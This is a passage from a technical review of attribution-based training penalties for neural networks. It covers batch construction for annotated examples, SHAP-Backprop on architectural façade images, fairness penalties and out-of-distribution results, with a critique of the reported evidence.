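In the standard method, $\lambda$ increases while the penalty is above $b$ and decreases while it is below. Ferreira and colleagues first trained on the penalty alone to find out how low it could go, then set the limit $b$ for the training data at about 1.5 times that minimum. From each run, they kept the version with the lowest task loss among those with a validation penalty below 1.1 times the validation limit. This brought the rollout penalty down to 0.033.

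A limit on the penalty is easier to interpret than a weight, especially with an absolute penalty on irrelevant features, where $b$ is the maximum average credit they may receive. But a limit near the minimum forces the network to match the reference even where the reference is wrong, and it can make training unstable. When attributions were computed as inputs times gradients, only about one run in three reduced both losses. The sweep is safer for removing one spurious feature without losing much accuracy.

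### Placing annotated examples in batches

Training usually processes the data in small random batches, and a few annotated examples scattered among them can easily have little effect. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. Neither was true in the other class, so a network could use either rule to distinguish the classes, but ordinary training always produced the corner rule.

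When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, the network switched from the rule about the corners to the rule about the top row. When every batch included some annotated images, 50 were enough. The network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of intermediate weights and numbers of annotations, so a partial fall in the penalty may mean that the network still partly relies on the spurious feature.

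If 50 of 20,000 images are annotated, a random batch of 256 contains 0.64 annotated images on average, and about 53% of batches contain none. In those batches only the task loss applies, and it can undo the penalty's effect. Putting annotated images in every batch prevents this, but it also trains the network on them more often, which has much the same effect as increasing $\lambda$. Ross and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

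To keep the meaning of $\lambda$ stable, draw each batch in two parts: a random sample $B$ from the whole training set for the task loss, and a small sample $B_A$ from the annotated examples for the penalty. Then average each part separately:

$$L=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{n\in B}\ell_n+\frac{\lambda}{|B_A|}\sum_{n\in B_A}\Omega_n .$$

Here $\ell_n$ and $\Omega_n$ are the task loss and the penalty for example $n$. The weight of the penalty no longer depends on how many annotated examples are in a batch. Using only $B$ for the task loss also stops the annotated examples from distorting the balance of classes. Since the network will see the same annotated examples many times, it may learn to satisfy the penalty only on those. Even with only 50 annotated examples, it is worth keeping about ten out of training to check for this.

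Choosing which examples to annotate may also help. Joshi and colleagues first trained a sentiment classifier without a penalty, then selected the 5% of reviews whose most important words had the lowest attributions. Annotating only these gave 96.5% accuracy on long reviews, compared with 92.4% for a random 5% and 95.5% for the full set. But annotating 50% by the same rule gave 93.5%, which is hard to explain if the rule selects useful examples. On synthetic sentences that tested specific language skills, partial annotation never beat training without a penalty. The evidence for this selection rule is therefore weaker than the evidence for including annotated examples in every batch.

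## SHAP-Backprop: training a detector against an expert knowledge graph

The penalties described so far require differentiating the attributions during training. SHAP-Backprop avoids this by comparing SHAP values with a reference explanation and using the disagreement to weight each part of the ordinary task loss. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in the journal Information Fusion and tested it mainly on photographs of building façades.

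### Parts, styles and the expert graph

The main dataset, MonuMAI, has about 1,500 photographs of façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Boxes mark the architectural parts in each photograph, such as horseshoe arches and triangular pediments. The experiments used 14 kinds of part.

The system, EXPLANet, classifies a façade in two stages. First, a standard object detector finds boxes and gives each one a probability for every kind of part. EXPLANet keeps the highest probability for each box and adds these up by kind to get a list of 14 numbers. For example, two rounded arches detected with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.65 give a value of 1.35 for rounded arches. Second, a small network with one hidden layer of 11 units predicts the style from the list.

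Kernel SHAP attributes the predicted style to these 14 numbers rather than pixels, so every attribution belongs to a part an art historian could name. The reference explanation is a graph of art historians' knowledge that links every part to every style, with +1 if the part is typical of the style and −1 if not. A trefoil arch has +1 for Gothic and −1 for the other three styles, while a rounded arch has +1 for Renaissance and Baroque.

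One graph covers the whole dataset, so nobody has to annotate explanations image by image. But the graph gives only the sign of each part's contribution to a style, so the classifier still has to learn how much each part matters. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues classified façades without training a classifier, by adding up the detected parts typical of each style, and got only 54.79% right.

### From misattribution to a weight

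Let $S_{i,k,j}$ be the SHAP value of part $j$ for style $k$ in image $i$, and let $K_{k,j}$ be the sign in the expert graph. The misattribution function is

$$\beta_{i,k,j}=\max(0,\,-K_{k,j}\,S_{i,k,j}).$$

This is the sign penalty from the previous section, applied to one part. The classifier's outputs are probabilities, so $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A part with a detected value of zero gets no misattribution, because there is no box whose loss could change.

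The method then turns $\beta$ into a weight $\alpha$, using the SHAP values for the building's true style. There are two versions:

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}=1+h\beta,\qquad \alpha_{\text{exponential}}=e^{h\beta}.$$

The constant $h$ was 1 in the experiments. Per-box weighting multiplies the loss for each box by the weight for its kind of part. Per-image weighting applies the largest weight of any part in the image to every box.

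Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the SHAP values for one sample image. The detector found only two kinds of part in it, rounded arches with a value of 1.35 and a trefoil arch with a value of 0.2. The trefoil arch has a SHAP value of 0.04 for Renaissance, where the graph has −1. If Renaissance is the true style, then

$$\beta=\max(0,\,-(-1)\times0.04)=0.04,$$

so the linear weight is 1.04 and the exponential weight is about 1.041. The rounded arches have a SHAP value of 0 for Renaissance, so their own weight is 1. Per-box weighting therefore makes the trefoil arch count 4% more and leaves the rounded arches alone, while per-image weighting makes both count 4% more. If the building is Baroque, the trefoil arch has a SHAP value of 0 and the rounded arches have 0.03, which agrees with the graph, so every weight is 1.

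### What the weight does to training

In each pass through the data, the procedure trains a classifier on the detector's current output, computes SHAP values for it, and uses them to weight the detector's loss. If $\ell_{i,b}$ is the loss for box $b$ in image $i$, the gradient for the detector's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\sum_i\sum_b\alpha_{i,b}\,\frac{\partial\ell_{i,b}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Differentiating the weights as well would add a second sum, with terms $\ell_{i,b}\,\partial\alpha_{i,b}/\partial\theta$. With these terms, gradient descent would also change the detector to reduce misattribution. SHAP-Backprop leaves them out, despite its name. They would have been hard to include anyway, because the detector ran in PyTorch and the classifier in TensorFlow, and each library tracks gradients only through its own calculations.

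*IMPACTX* (2025) cites a survey that groups methods for improving models with explanations by whether they change the data, the intermediate features, the loss or the gradient. SHAP-Backprop changes the loss, but its loss weights are constants during differentiation, so they only make some gradients larger.

Larger gradients help when a detection error causes the misattribution. If the trefoil arch detected in the sample image isn't really there, the extra weight pushes the detector harder to reject that box, and once the detected value reaches zero, the classifier can't use the arch as evidence for Renaissance. But if the arch is real, the extra weight makes the detector more confident about it, so the classifier receives a higher value for the same part and can still use it as evidence for Renaissance.

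The classifier trains on its ordinary loss, with no penalty for disagreeing with the graph. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention such a penalty but did not try it. They chose the detector because repeated detection errors are one source of misattribution. Their plots suggest that the classifier may be another, since flat arches contributed to Renaissance predictions although the graph links them only to Hispanic-Muslim buildings. If the detector finds flat arches correctly, the fault lies in the classifier, which SHAP-Backprop cannot correct directly.

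Reweighting also has little effect when the task loss is already low. The two networks compared in the first section both have a task loss of zero, so their reweighted losses are also zero and cannot distinguish them.

### Results on façades

The main comparison used Faster R-CNN as the detector and measured detection quality by mean average precision, which is higher when the detector finds the right parts in the right places. Graph disagreement measures how much the SHAP values conflict with the expert graph on test images.

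| Training | Detection quality | Style accuracy (%) | Graph disagreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5 | 86.8 | 0.93 |
| Linear, per box | 42.4 | 86.3 | 0.69 |
| Exponential, per box | 42.3 | 88.6 | 1.16 |
| Linear, per image | 41.9 | 87.2 | 0.55 |
| Exponential, per image | 44.2 | 88.6 | 1.09 |

Linear per-image weighting reduced disagreement with the knowledge graph by about 40% and hardly changed accuracy. Both exponential versions raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points but also increased disagreement. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the linear scheme is stronger and that its reduction in disagreement is large enough to show that the method improves interpretability. They attribute the unstable accuracy figures partly to randomness in training, since they estimated SHAP values from a random subset of reference examples, and suggest that more tuning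 could reduce the instability.

Little in the formulas explains why the linear and exponential versions behave so differently. The largest SHAP value in the sample image has a magnitude of 0.16. A misattribution of that size would give a linear weight of 1.16 and an exponential weight of 1.17. The weights diverge only for severe misattributions, reaching 2 and 2.72 when $\beta=1$. If most misattributions are as small as those in the sample, the two per-image versions trained on nearly the same loss, yet one had half the disagreement of the other. Variation between training runs could produce this gap, and the results have no error bars to rule that out.

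The accuracy differences are also small. The test set was 20% of the data, or about 300 photographs, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points is about one photograph and 1.8 points is about five. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about two points for a test set of this size.

Changing the detector affected accuracy more than SHAP-Backprop did. With RetinaNet and standard training, detection quality was 49.5, accuracy 90.4% and graph disagreement 0.86. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues infer that better detectors lead to more accurate and interpretable classifiers. The SHAP-Backprop results do not follow that pattern, because the version with the least disagreement had the worst detection quality, and the version with the best detection quality had more disagreement than standard training.

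An appendix reports experiments on PASCAL-Part, a dataset of objects and their parts with more classes and more kinds of part than MonuMAI. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues cite these experiments when they warn that poor annotations can harm interpretability. This is a particular risk for SHAP-Backprop because a larger weight pushes the detector harder towards the annotations, including their mistakes.

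### Measuring success with the same graph

To measure disagreement, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues build a second graph from the SHAP values of each test image. They count a part as present if its detected value is above 0.05. They link each present part to every style for which its SHAP value is positive, and each absent part to every style for which its SHAP value is negative, because its absence counts against that style. The sample image produces six edges.

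| Part | Detected value | Edge to | SHAP value | Typical in the expert graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trefoil arch | 0.2 | Renaissance | 0.04 | No |
| Rounded arch | 1.35 | Baroque | 0.03 | Yes |
| Horseshoe arch | 0 | Hispanic-Muslim | −0.16 | Yes |
| Pointed arch | 0 | Gothic | −0.15 | Yes |
| Ogee arch | 0 | Gothic | −0.08 | Yes |
| Broken pediment | 0 | Baroque | −0.16 | Yes |

The measure is a graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe theirs as in effect a count of the wrong edges, so this image scores 1. A full edit distance would also count missing edges, such as the one between the trefoil arch and Gothic. If the published scores are averages over images, standard training left about one wrong edge per image, and linear per-image weighting left about one for every two images.

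The training loss and the evaluation measure use the same kind of SHAP values and the same expert graph. Lower disagreement on test images shows that the agreement extends beyond the training photographs. But an error in the SHAP estimates or in the graph would affect both training and evaluation, and the score would not reveal it. An independent test would need to alter the parts in a façade and record how the predicted style changes.

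Disagreement can also fall without any change in what the classifier has learned. If the detected value of the trefoil arch drops from 0.2 to 0.04 and its SHAP value stays positive, the part counts as absent and the wrong edge disappears. The classifier may still treat trefoil arches as evidence for Renaissance whenever the detector finds a clear one. Detecting fewer parts can therefore improve the score, and detection quality did fall slightly in the version with the lowest disagreement. Reporting the number of detected parts and the total number of edges would help rule this out.

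The count also ignores size, so a SHAP value of 0.001 with the wrong sign adds as much as one of 0.3. The measure includes misattribution for styles other than the true one, although this has no effect on the weights. The results are therefore consistent with SHAP-Backprop reducing misattribution, but they can't show whether the classifier came to rely on more suitable parts.

### Acting on the classifier instead

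*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes a similar two-stage system but applies the penalty to the classifier. One network turns an image of simple objects into a table of their shapes, sizes, colours and materials, and a second network predicts the image's class from the table. The experiments used a pretrained first network and trained the second with a mismatch penalty on integrated gradients, so the derivative of the attribution reached the network making the mistake.

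The training images contained deliberate spurious features. In one class, which required a large cube and a large cylinder, the cube was always grey in training but had random colours in the test images. On a dataset with three classes, the penalty raised test accuracy from 81.71% to 91.31%, with error margins of about three points on each figure. On a dataset with seven classes, it raised accuracy from 90.97% to 94.96%, with margins below one point. These gains are better evidence for the penalty than a fall in graph disagreement, because the test images broke the link between the spurious features and the classes.

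A simpler correction, consisting only of a rule against using the colour grey, had a less even effect. It raised accuracy on the class with the grey cubes from 52.98% to 83.50%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, so average accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%.

However, differentiating through an attribution does not guarantee control over individual features. *The Impact of an XAI-Augmented Approach on Binary Classification with Scarce Data* (2024) describes an image classifier whose loss includes a term that sums the expected-gradients attributions for an image and compares the total with the correct label. By completeness, the exact total is the same however the credit is divided among the pixels, so the term can affect the size of the output but does not indicate which pixels should matter.

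*Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) presents a way to enforce a reference explanation without differentiating any attributions, by turning corrected attributions into extra training examples. If an expert decides that removing feature $i$ should lower the output by $R_i^*$, the new example has that feature at its baseline value and a target of $y-R_i^*$, where $y$ is the correct output on the original input. The method sets up similar equations for SHAP values, using all the features at once.

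Suppose feature 2 in the two-feature network is spurious. Removing it from $(1,1)$ should not change the output, so the new input $(1,0)$ gets a target of 1. Removing feature 1 should lower the output by 1, so $(0,1)$ gets a target of 0. Training on both examples teaches the network to output feature 1. Unlike reweighting, this gives the network a task loss on inputs where the spurious feature makes a difference. It also works for models without usable gradients, although most classifiers need a class as the target, and $y-R_i^*$ may be a fraction.

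### A successor without the SHAP loss

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of SHAP-Backprop between 2022 and 2026. The closest successor is *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the original paper. It replaced the detector with a network that assigns each pixel to a part, and the small classifier with logistic regression on a list of which parts are present. The logistic regression learned from the annotated parts, with no penalty on SHAP values.

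The new system classified 94.04% of MonuMAI façades correctly, compared with 90.40% for the RetinaNet version of EXPLANet. On PASCAL-Part the figures were 88.30% and 82.4%. Conventional image classifiers, which do not identify parts first, still scored about two percentage points higher on both datasets.

Bennetot and colleagues also reported a graph edit distance of zero from the historians' graph. This figure cannot be compared with SHAP-Backprop's 0.55, because they drew one graph for the whole model, with an edge wherever the logistic regression had a positive weight. Still, the result suggests that a simple classifier trained on correctly labelled parts can learn the historians' signs without a penalty.

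The model can still misclassify a building even if the signs of its weights all match the knowledge graph. The historians consider rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes typical of both Baroque and Renaissance buildings, and the logistic regression gave all three positive weights for both styles. But the weights for rounded arches were 0.13 for Baroque and 0.01 for Renaissance, and the other two parts also had larger weights for Baroque. Bennetot and colleagues point out that the model will therefore classify a façade with only these three parts as Baroque, even though it could equally be Renaissance according to the graph.

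## Whether the penalty improves accuracy on new data

A mismatch penalty can raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the test data come from. Suppose a spurious feature indicates the correct label 95% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time elsewhere, while the intended feature is right 90% of the time everywhere. An ordinary network that uses the spurious feature scores 95% on data like the training data and 50% on other data, while a penalised network that uses the intended feature scores 90% on both. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points on data like the training data and raises it by 40 points on other data, so it raises overall accuracy if more than a ninth of future cases come from elsewhere.

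Few of the experiments that measure this used Shapley values themselves. Most penalised plain gradients or expected gradients.

### When a spurious feature stops working

The largest gains occur on test sets in which a known spurious feature no longer predicts the label. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, which scored 55% on the test images without the penalty. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the gradient penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching the same design's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

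Ross and colleagues' second test, Iris-Cancer, has only 100 examples. They joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, pairing one flower species with each tumour class, so that either group of features predicts the label. Over 350 random splits, the ordinary network's accuracy averaged 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower features from the test set. With a penalty on the flower features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

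Ross and colleagues added both spurious features themselves, so they knew exactly where to find them. In cases this clear, it would be simpler to delete the flower columns or blank the corners of the images before training.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also tried to find spurious features that nobody had marked. It trained an ordinary network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients on each example, trained a new network with a penalty on those inputs, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the first penalised network matched the accuracy reached on ordinary MNIST, but the last one went back to using the grey squares on some images. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. Training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which network to keep, and an expert would have to inspect the networks' explanations.

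Gains tend to be smaller when the difference between training and test data arises naturally. In Joshi and colleagues' film-review experiments, the absolute penalty on inputs times gradients hardly changed accuracy on other short reviews (94.1%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training). It raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon product reviews and from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp restaurant reviews.

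Another test used film reviews paired with versions that people had edited to reverse their meaning. With the penalty, the share of pairs in which the network classified both versions correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. This is useful evidence because a network that relies on incidental words will often give both versions the same label.

On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the squared penalty raised the F1 score from 76.2 to 79.0 on test data from the training source, and from 46.2 to 54.2 on a different dataset. However, when a separate model learned to produce the attributions, one penalty formula lowered accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 74.7%.

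### When training data are scarce

A reference explanation can also replace some of the examples a network would otherwise need. Ross and colleagues showed this with their small coloured images, where either the corners or the top row is enough to identify the class. When they penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while the ordinary network needed almost 10,000.

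Penalising the corners, however, lowered accuracy below that of the ordinary network when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four colours, the corners can match in only four ways, but the three top pixels can all differ in $4\times3\times2=24$ ways. Ruling out an easy spurious feature can therefore increase the amount of data a network needs.

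Erion and colleagues tested their sparsity penalty on a health survey of about 13,000 people. Each network used 35 variables, such as age and laboratory results, to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on 100 people, used another 100 to choose the penalty weight, and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Models trained with the sparsity penalty had a higher average AUC than models trained the ordinary way or with nearly all the other penalties tested.

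We can also use the $t$-statistics to judge how consistent the advantage was. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{200}$ gives the average advantage in standard deviations of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, we can use this to estimate how often the sparsity penalty would do better on a new sample of 100 people.

| Compared with | $t$ | Implied share of samples won |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.2 | 94% |
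| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 17.1 | 89% |
| The same sparsity penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 | 86% |
| Absolute penalty on all the network's weights | 4.3 | 62% |

The method looks much stronger when compared with no penalty than when compared with a standard penalty on the network's weights, which needs no attributions. The standard penalty would still do better than the method on about 38% of samples. Each network also depended on 200 labelled people rather than 100, because the validation set influenced the choice of penalty strength. The test groups were nearly identical across the 200 repetitions, so the results provide little evidence about people outside this survey.

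### Drug response in new patients

Erion and colleagues trained neural networks with their gene-graph penalty to predict how patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, would respond to drugs. The target was the drug concentration that kills half of a patient's tumour cells. The data contained 30,816 examples from 218 patients and 145 drugs. No patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test measured accuracy on new patients.

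Erion and colleagues first trained an ordinary network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between the task loss and the graph penalty. Over ten training runs, the penalised networks explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the ordinary ones ($t=3.59$, $p=0.002$). With ten runs of each kind, this $t$-value means that the averages differed by about 1.6 times the standard deviation across runs. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from random variation in training, but it could still be too small to matter in practice. The significance test also does not account for the choice of patients, and the test set contained only about 44.

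Several controls support the result. Training for five extra passes without the graph penalty made no significant difference ($p=0.76$), so longer training does not explain the gain. Training with a randomised graph that had the same number of links was not significantly better than ordinary training ($p=0.23$), though this does not prove that the randomised graph had no effect. Comparing the real and randomised graphs directly would be stronger evidence. The penalised network also beat a graph convolutional network, which builds the gene graph into its layers ($p=0.004$).

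### Noisy images and the cost in clean accuracy

Erion and colleagues tested their neighbouring-pixel penalty on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, but on clean images it was less accurate (85.0% compared with 93.0%).

The penalty weight determines how much accuracy is lost. The result above used the rule that allowed a 10% loss. Under the 1% rule, the chosen weight was ten times smaller, clean accuracy was 92.5%, and robustness improved modestly.

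Accuracy also fell on ImageNet, the larger set of photographs, where training with the penalty started from an already trained network. After one further pass through the data, accuracy dropped from 70.9% to 69.9%. Another quarter of a pass with twice the penalty weight lowered it to 67.4%.

Encouraging smoothness is an indirect way to prepare a network for noise. Someone who knows what kind of noise to expect could instead add it to the training images. Erion and colleagues did not compare their penalty with this alternative.

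### Expected gradients or plain gradients

In each of these experiments, Erion and colleagues also applied the same penalty to plain gradients.

| Experiment | Penalty on expected gradients | Same penalty on plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Drug response | Better than ordinary training | No significant improvement |
| Survival | Higher AUC | Lower AUC |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, 10% rule | Large gain in robustness | No comparable gain |
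| CIFAR-10 with noise, 1% rule | Modest gain | Modest gain |
| MNIST with noise, 1% rule | Gain in robustness | Similar gain |

Expected gradients did better than plain gradients when the penalty concerned each feature's overall importance, which plain gradients can miss because of saturation. The two performed about equally when the penalty was weak or the images were simple.

Penalising plain gradients can be enough when a feature is known to be irrelevant, as on Decoy MNIST. Rieger and colleagues compared both kinds of gradient penalty with their own group method. Erion and colleagues report that both gradient penalties did better on digits with grey decoys, while the group method did better on coloured digits. Expected gradients with one sample take about as much compute as plain gradients, so they are the safer choice when it is unclear whether plain gradients will be enough.

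### Fairness penalties

A person's sex or age may predict an outcome in both the training and test data, yet people may still want a model not to depend on it. In that case the penalty is likely to reduce accuracy, because it keeps the model from using information that helps it predict the outcome.

Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, applied this idea to models made of many decision trees. Instead of penalising the main model's own attributions, they repeatedly fitted a second, very simple model that predicts the main model's scores from the protected attribute $z$ alone:

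$$\text{score}\approx\alpha+\beta z .$$

With $z$ equal to 0 or 1, the SHAP value of the attribute for person $i$ is $\phi_i=\beta(z_i-\bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average of $z$. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares. For $N$ people, with a share $p$ in group 1, this is

$$\sum_i\phi_i^2=N\,p(1-p)\,\beta^2 .$$

In this regression, $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The penalty is therefore a multiple of the squared gap in average scores, which can be written without Shapley values. It has one advantage over penalising the main model's attribution to sex or age, because the gap includes indirect effects. A model that never receives a person's sex as an input has a baseline attribution of zero for it, but can still produce different scores for men and women through related features such as occupation.

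Hickey and colleagues used this penalty with XGBoost. They then modified AdaBoost, which builds a model in rounds and gives more weight to examples the previous round misclassified. Their version also gives more weight to people with a favourable true outcome whose group membership has a negative SHAP value.

They used three datasets:

- Synthetic data, in which about 90% of the favourable outcomes went to one group.
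- Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute.
- A commercial credit dataset, with age over 50 as the protected attribute.

The table shows how the results differ from those of ordinary training. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of favourable predictions. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true outcome was favourable.

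| Data and model | $\lambda$ | Accuracy or precision | AUC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 0.9 | Accuracy −0.04 | −0.04 | Down by about 0.35 | Down to 0.018 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.9 | Accuracy −0.04, to 0.80 | −0.04, to 0.83 | Lower | Lower |
| Credit, XGBoost | 0.7 | Precision −0.10 | −0.06 | Down to 0.035 | Down to 0.013 |
| Synthetic, AdaBoost | 0.9 | Accuracy −0.08, to 0.75 | −0.03, to 0.84 | Lower | Lower |
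| Adult, AdaBoost | 0.9 | Accuracy −0.02 | −0.01 | Down to 0.03 | Down to 0.01 |
| Credit, AdaBoost | 0.2 | Precision −0.01, to 0.85 | About the same | Down by about 50% | Down by about 61% |

A small loss in accuracy can accompany a large change in a model's decisions. On Adult, XGBoost's precision (the share of its favourable predictions that were correct) rose from 0.76 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell to 0.80. About 24% of the people in the test set earned more than $50,000. These figures imply that the ordinary model identified nearly half of the high earners and the penalised model only about one in six. A model that gives hardly anyone a favourable prediction will also have a small gap between groups.

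The credit data show the same problem in the other direction. Hickey and colleagues required a score of at least 0.85 for a favourable decision. At $\lambda=0.9$, XGBoost gave every customer a score above 0.85, so both gaps fell to zero. Accuracy rose from 0.744 to 0.837, but only because most customers actually had a favourable outcome. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell by about 0.07. Hickey and colleagues therefore point to the model with $\lambda=0.7$. Results for fairness penalties should include the share of favourable decisions as well as the gaps.

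### Object masks in 2026

Accuracy can also improve on test images from the same source as the training images. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, trained image classifiers to rely on the object that people had outlined in each picture. Their attributions are not Shapley values, although they also come from running the network on incomplete inputs. They divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set $S$ that supports the correct label $y$, using the score

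$$F(S)=p(y\mid S)+1-p(y\mid \text{all regions except }S).$$

The score is high when the regions in $S$ are enough for the correct prediction and the rest of the image is not. If the most important region lies outside the outlined object, training lowers that region's score. A further term penalises the amount that lower-ranked regions outside the object add to the score. The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence.

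For a single region, $F$ reflects the effect of adding it to an empty image and of removing it from the full one. The Shapley value also includes the effect of adding it to each group of regions in between. With only two regions there are no such groups, and $F$ equals twice the Shapley value plus a constant. In the two-feature network from the first section, $F$ is 0.9 for feature 1 and 1.1 for feature 2, compared with Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.55.

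Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. They also included two controls that used the same outlines but no attributions. One randomly removed the background from training images, and the other pasted each object onto the background of a different image. The accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Background removed | Background swapped | *Where Not to Learn* | Training time |
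|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 10.9× |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 4.4× |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 1.8× |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 3.7× |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 | 2.7× |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 6.9× |

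The last column gives the time per pass through the data relative to ordinary training. Predictions take no longer than before.

On average, the new method beat ordinary training by 4.5 percentage points, but removing backgrounds alone gained 3.5. The new method beat the better of the two background controls in only three of the six comparisons. The gain of nearly 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench is weak evidence for the attribution penalty, because every method that used the outlines achieved about the same accuracy. The penalty was more clearly better on ImageNet-S with ViT and ResNet-101, where it beat both controls by more than two points.

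The choice of attribution also affected accuracy. Two older penalties, which apply when a network's activation maps highlight areas outside the object, lowered ViT's accuracy on ImageNet-S from 79.1% to about 70%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the networks on noisy images, with one training run for each method. For CLIP, noise reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 60.8% to 60.0% and the penalised network's from 65.5% to 61.6%. The penalised network was still more accurate, but its accuracy fell further. For ResNet-101, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 12.2% and the penalised network's from 55.9% to 45.7%.

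Chen and colleagues extended the method to AgentCPM-GUI, a model that operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap. They collected 936 tasks and marked the correct button in each. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 84.6% of test tasks. Hiding or blurring everything but the correct button during training gave 86.2%, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct taps gave 87.7%, and the attribution penalty gave 89.2%. These percentages match 55, 56, 57 and 58 successes out of 65, so the gap between the attribution penalty and reinforcement learning may be a single task. Chen and colleagues trained each version once and describe the result as preliminary.

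### Tabular data without a known fault

Recent experiments with SHAP values on tabular data show little change in accuracy. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes ShapPFN, a network trained with an added SHAP loss on 256,000 artificial datasets so that it can make predictions for new tables. Its average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a comparable network with a different design and no SHAP loss. ShapPFN scored 0.837 when the weight of the SHAP loss was set to zero, so the loss made up for a small disadvantage in the design.

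Saadallah's SHAP penalties raised LightGBM's average AUC on classification tasks from 0.9592 to 0.9641. CatBoost, another tree-based program, reached 0.9621 without the penalties. Saadallah reports no error margins, so a difference of this size may be random variation.

Neither experiment used a reference explanation to correct a known fault in the model, and there is less room for a penalty to improve accuracy when the model trained without it already relies on useful features.

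### Estimating the gain in advance

An ordinary network is worth testing on a small set of examples in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label before anyone annotates a large dataset. The drop in accuracy roughly indicates how much a penalty could recover. On Decoy MNIST, the ordinary network scored 41 points lower than the same design did on ordinary MNIST, and the penalty recovered nearly all of that. On Iris-Cancer, the drop was 11 points. If accuracy hardly falls, the penalty is unlikely to help much under those conditions, even if the network's attributions look wrong.

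When the problem is a lack of data, the penalised network should be compared with an ordinary network trained on the extra labels that annotators could have produced in the same time. If marking the evidence in one example takes as long as labelling five new ones, the ordinary network should get five more labelled examples for each one marked. The comparison should also include a standard penalty on the weights, because it came closest to the sparsity penalty in the survival experiment and requires no annotation.

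## Whether the reference is what causes the gain

A penalised network can outperform an ordinary one even if the reference explanation contributes nothing. An extra loss term makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely, which can by itself improve accuracy on new data. This effect is called regularisation. If the training data contain a spurious feature, a network that fits them less closely may also rely less on that feature. Researchers test whether the content of the reference matters by training the same network with a random or deliberately wrong reference and comparing the results.

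A little algebra shows why a random reference can have an effect. Suppose training draws a new target $t_i$ for every feature at every step, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The average squared penalty on feature $i$ is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(\phi_i-t_i)^2\big]=(\phi_i-m)^2+s^2 .$$

The variance is a constant, so the network trains as if every feature had the same target $m$. Similarly, a random mask that marks each feature as irrelevant with probability $q$ gives an average penalty of $q\sum_i\phi_i^2$, which shrinks all the attributions. If the random reference instead stays fixed for each example, the network can memorise it, as it can memorise wrong labels, and this may interfere with learning the task.

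Training with a wrong reference is a stricter test of whether the reference causes the gain. In the two-feature network, penalising either feature leads to a network that outputs the other. If one of the features is spurious, the right and wrong references should therefore have opposite effects on accuracy under distribution shift.

### Random references in visual question answering

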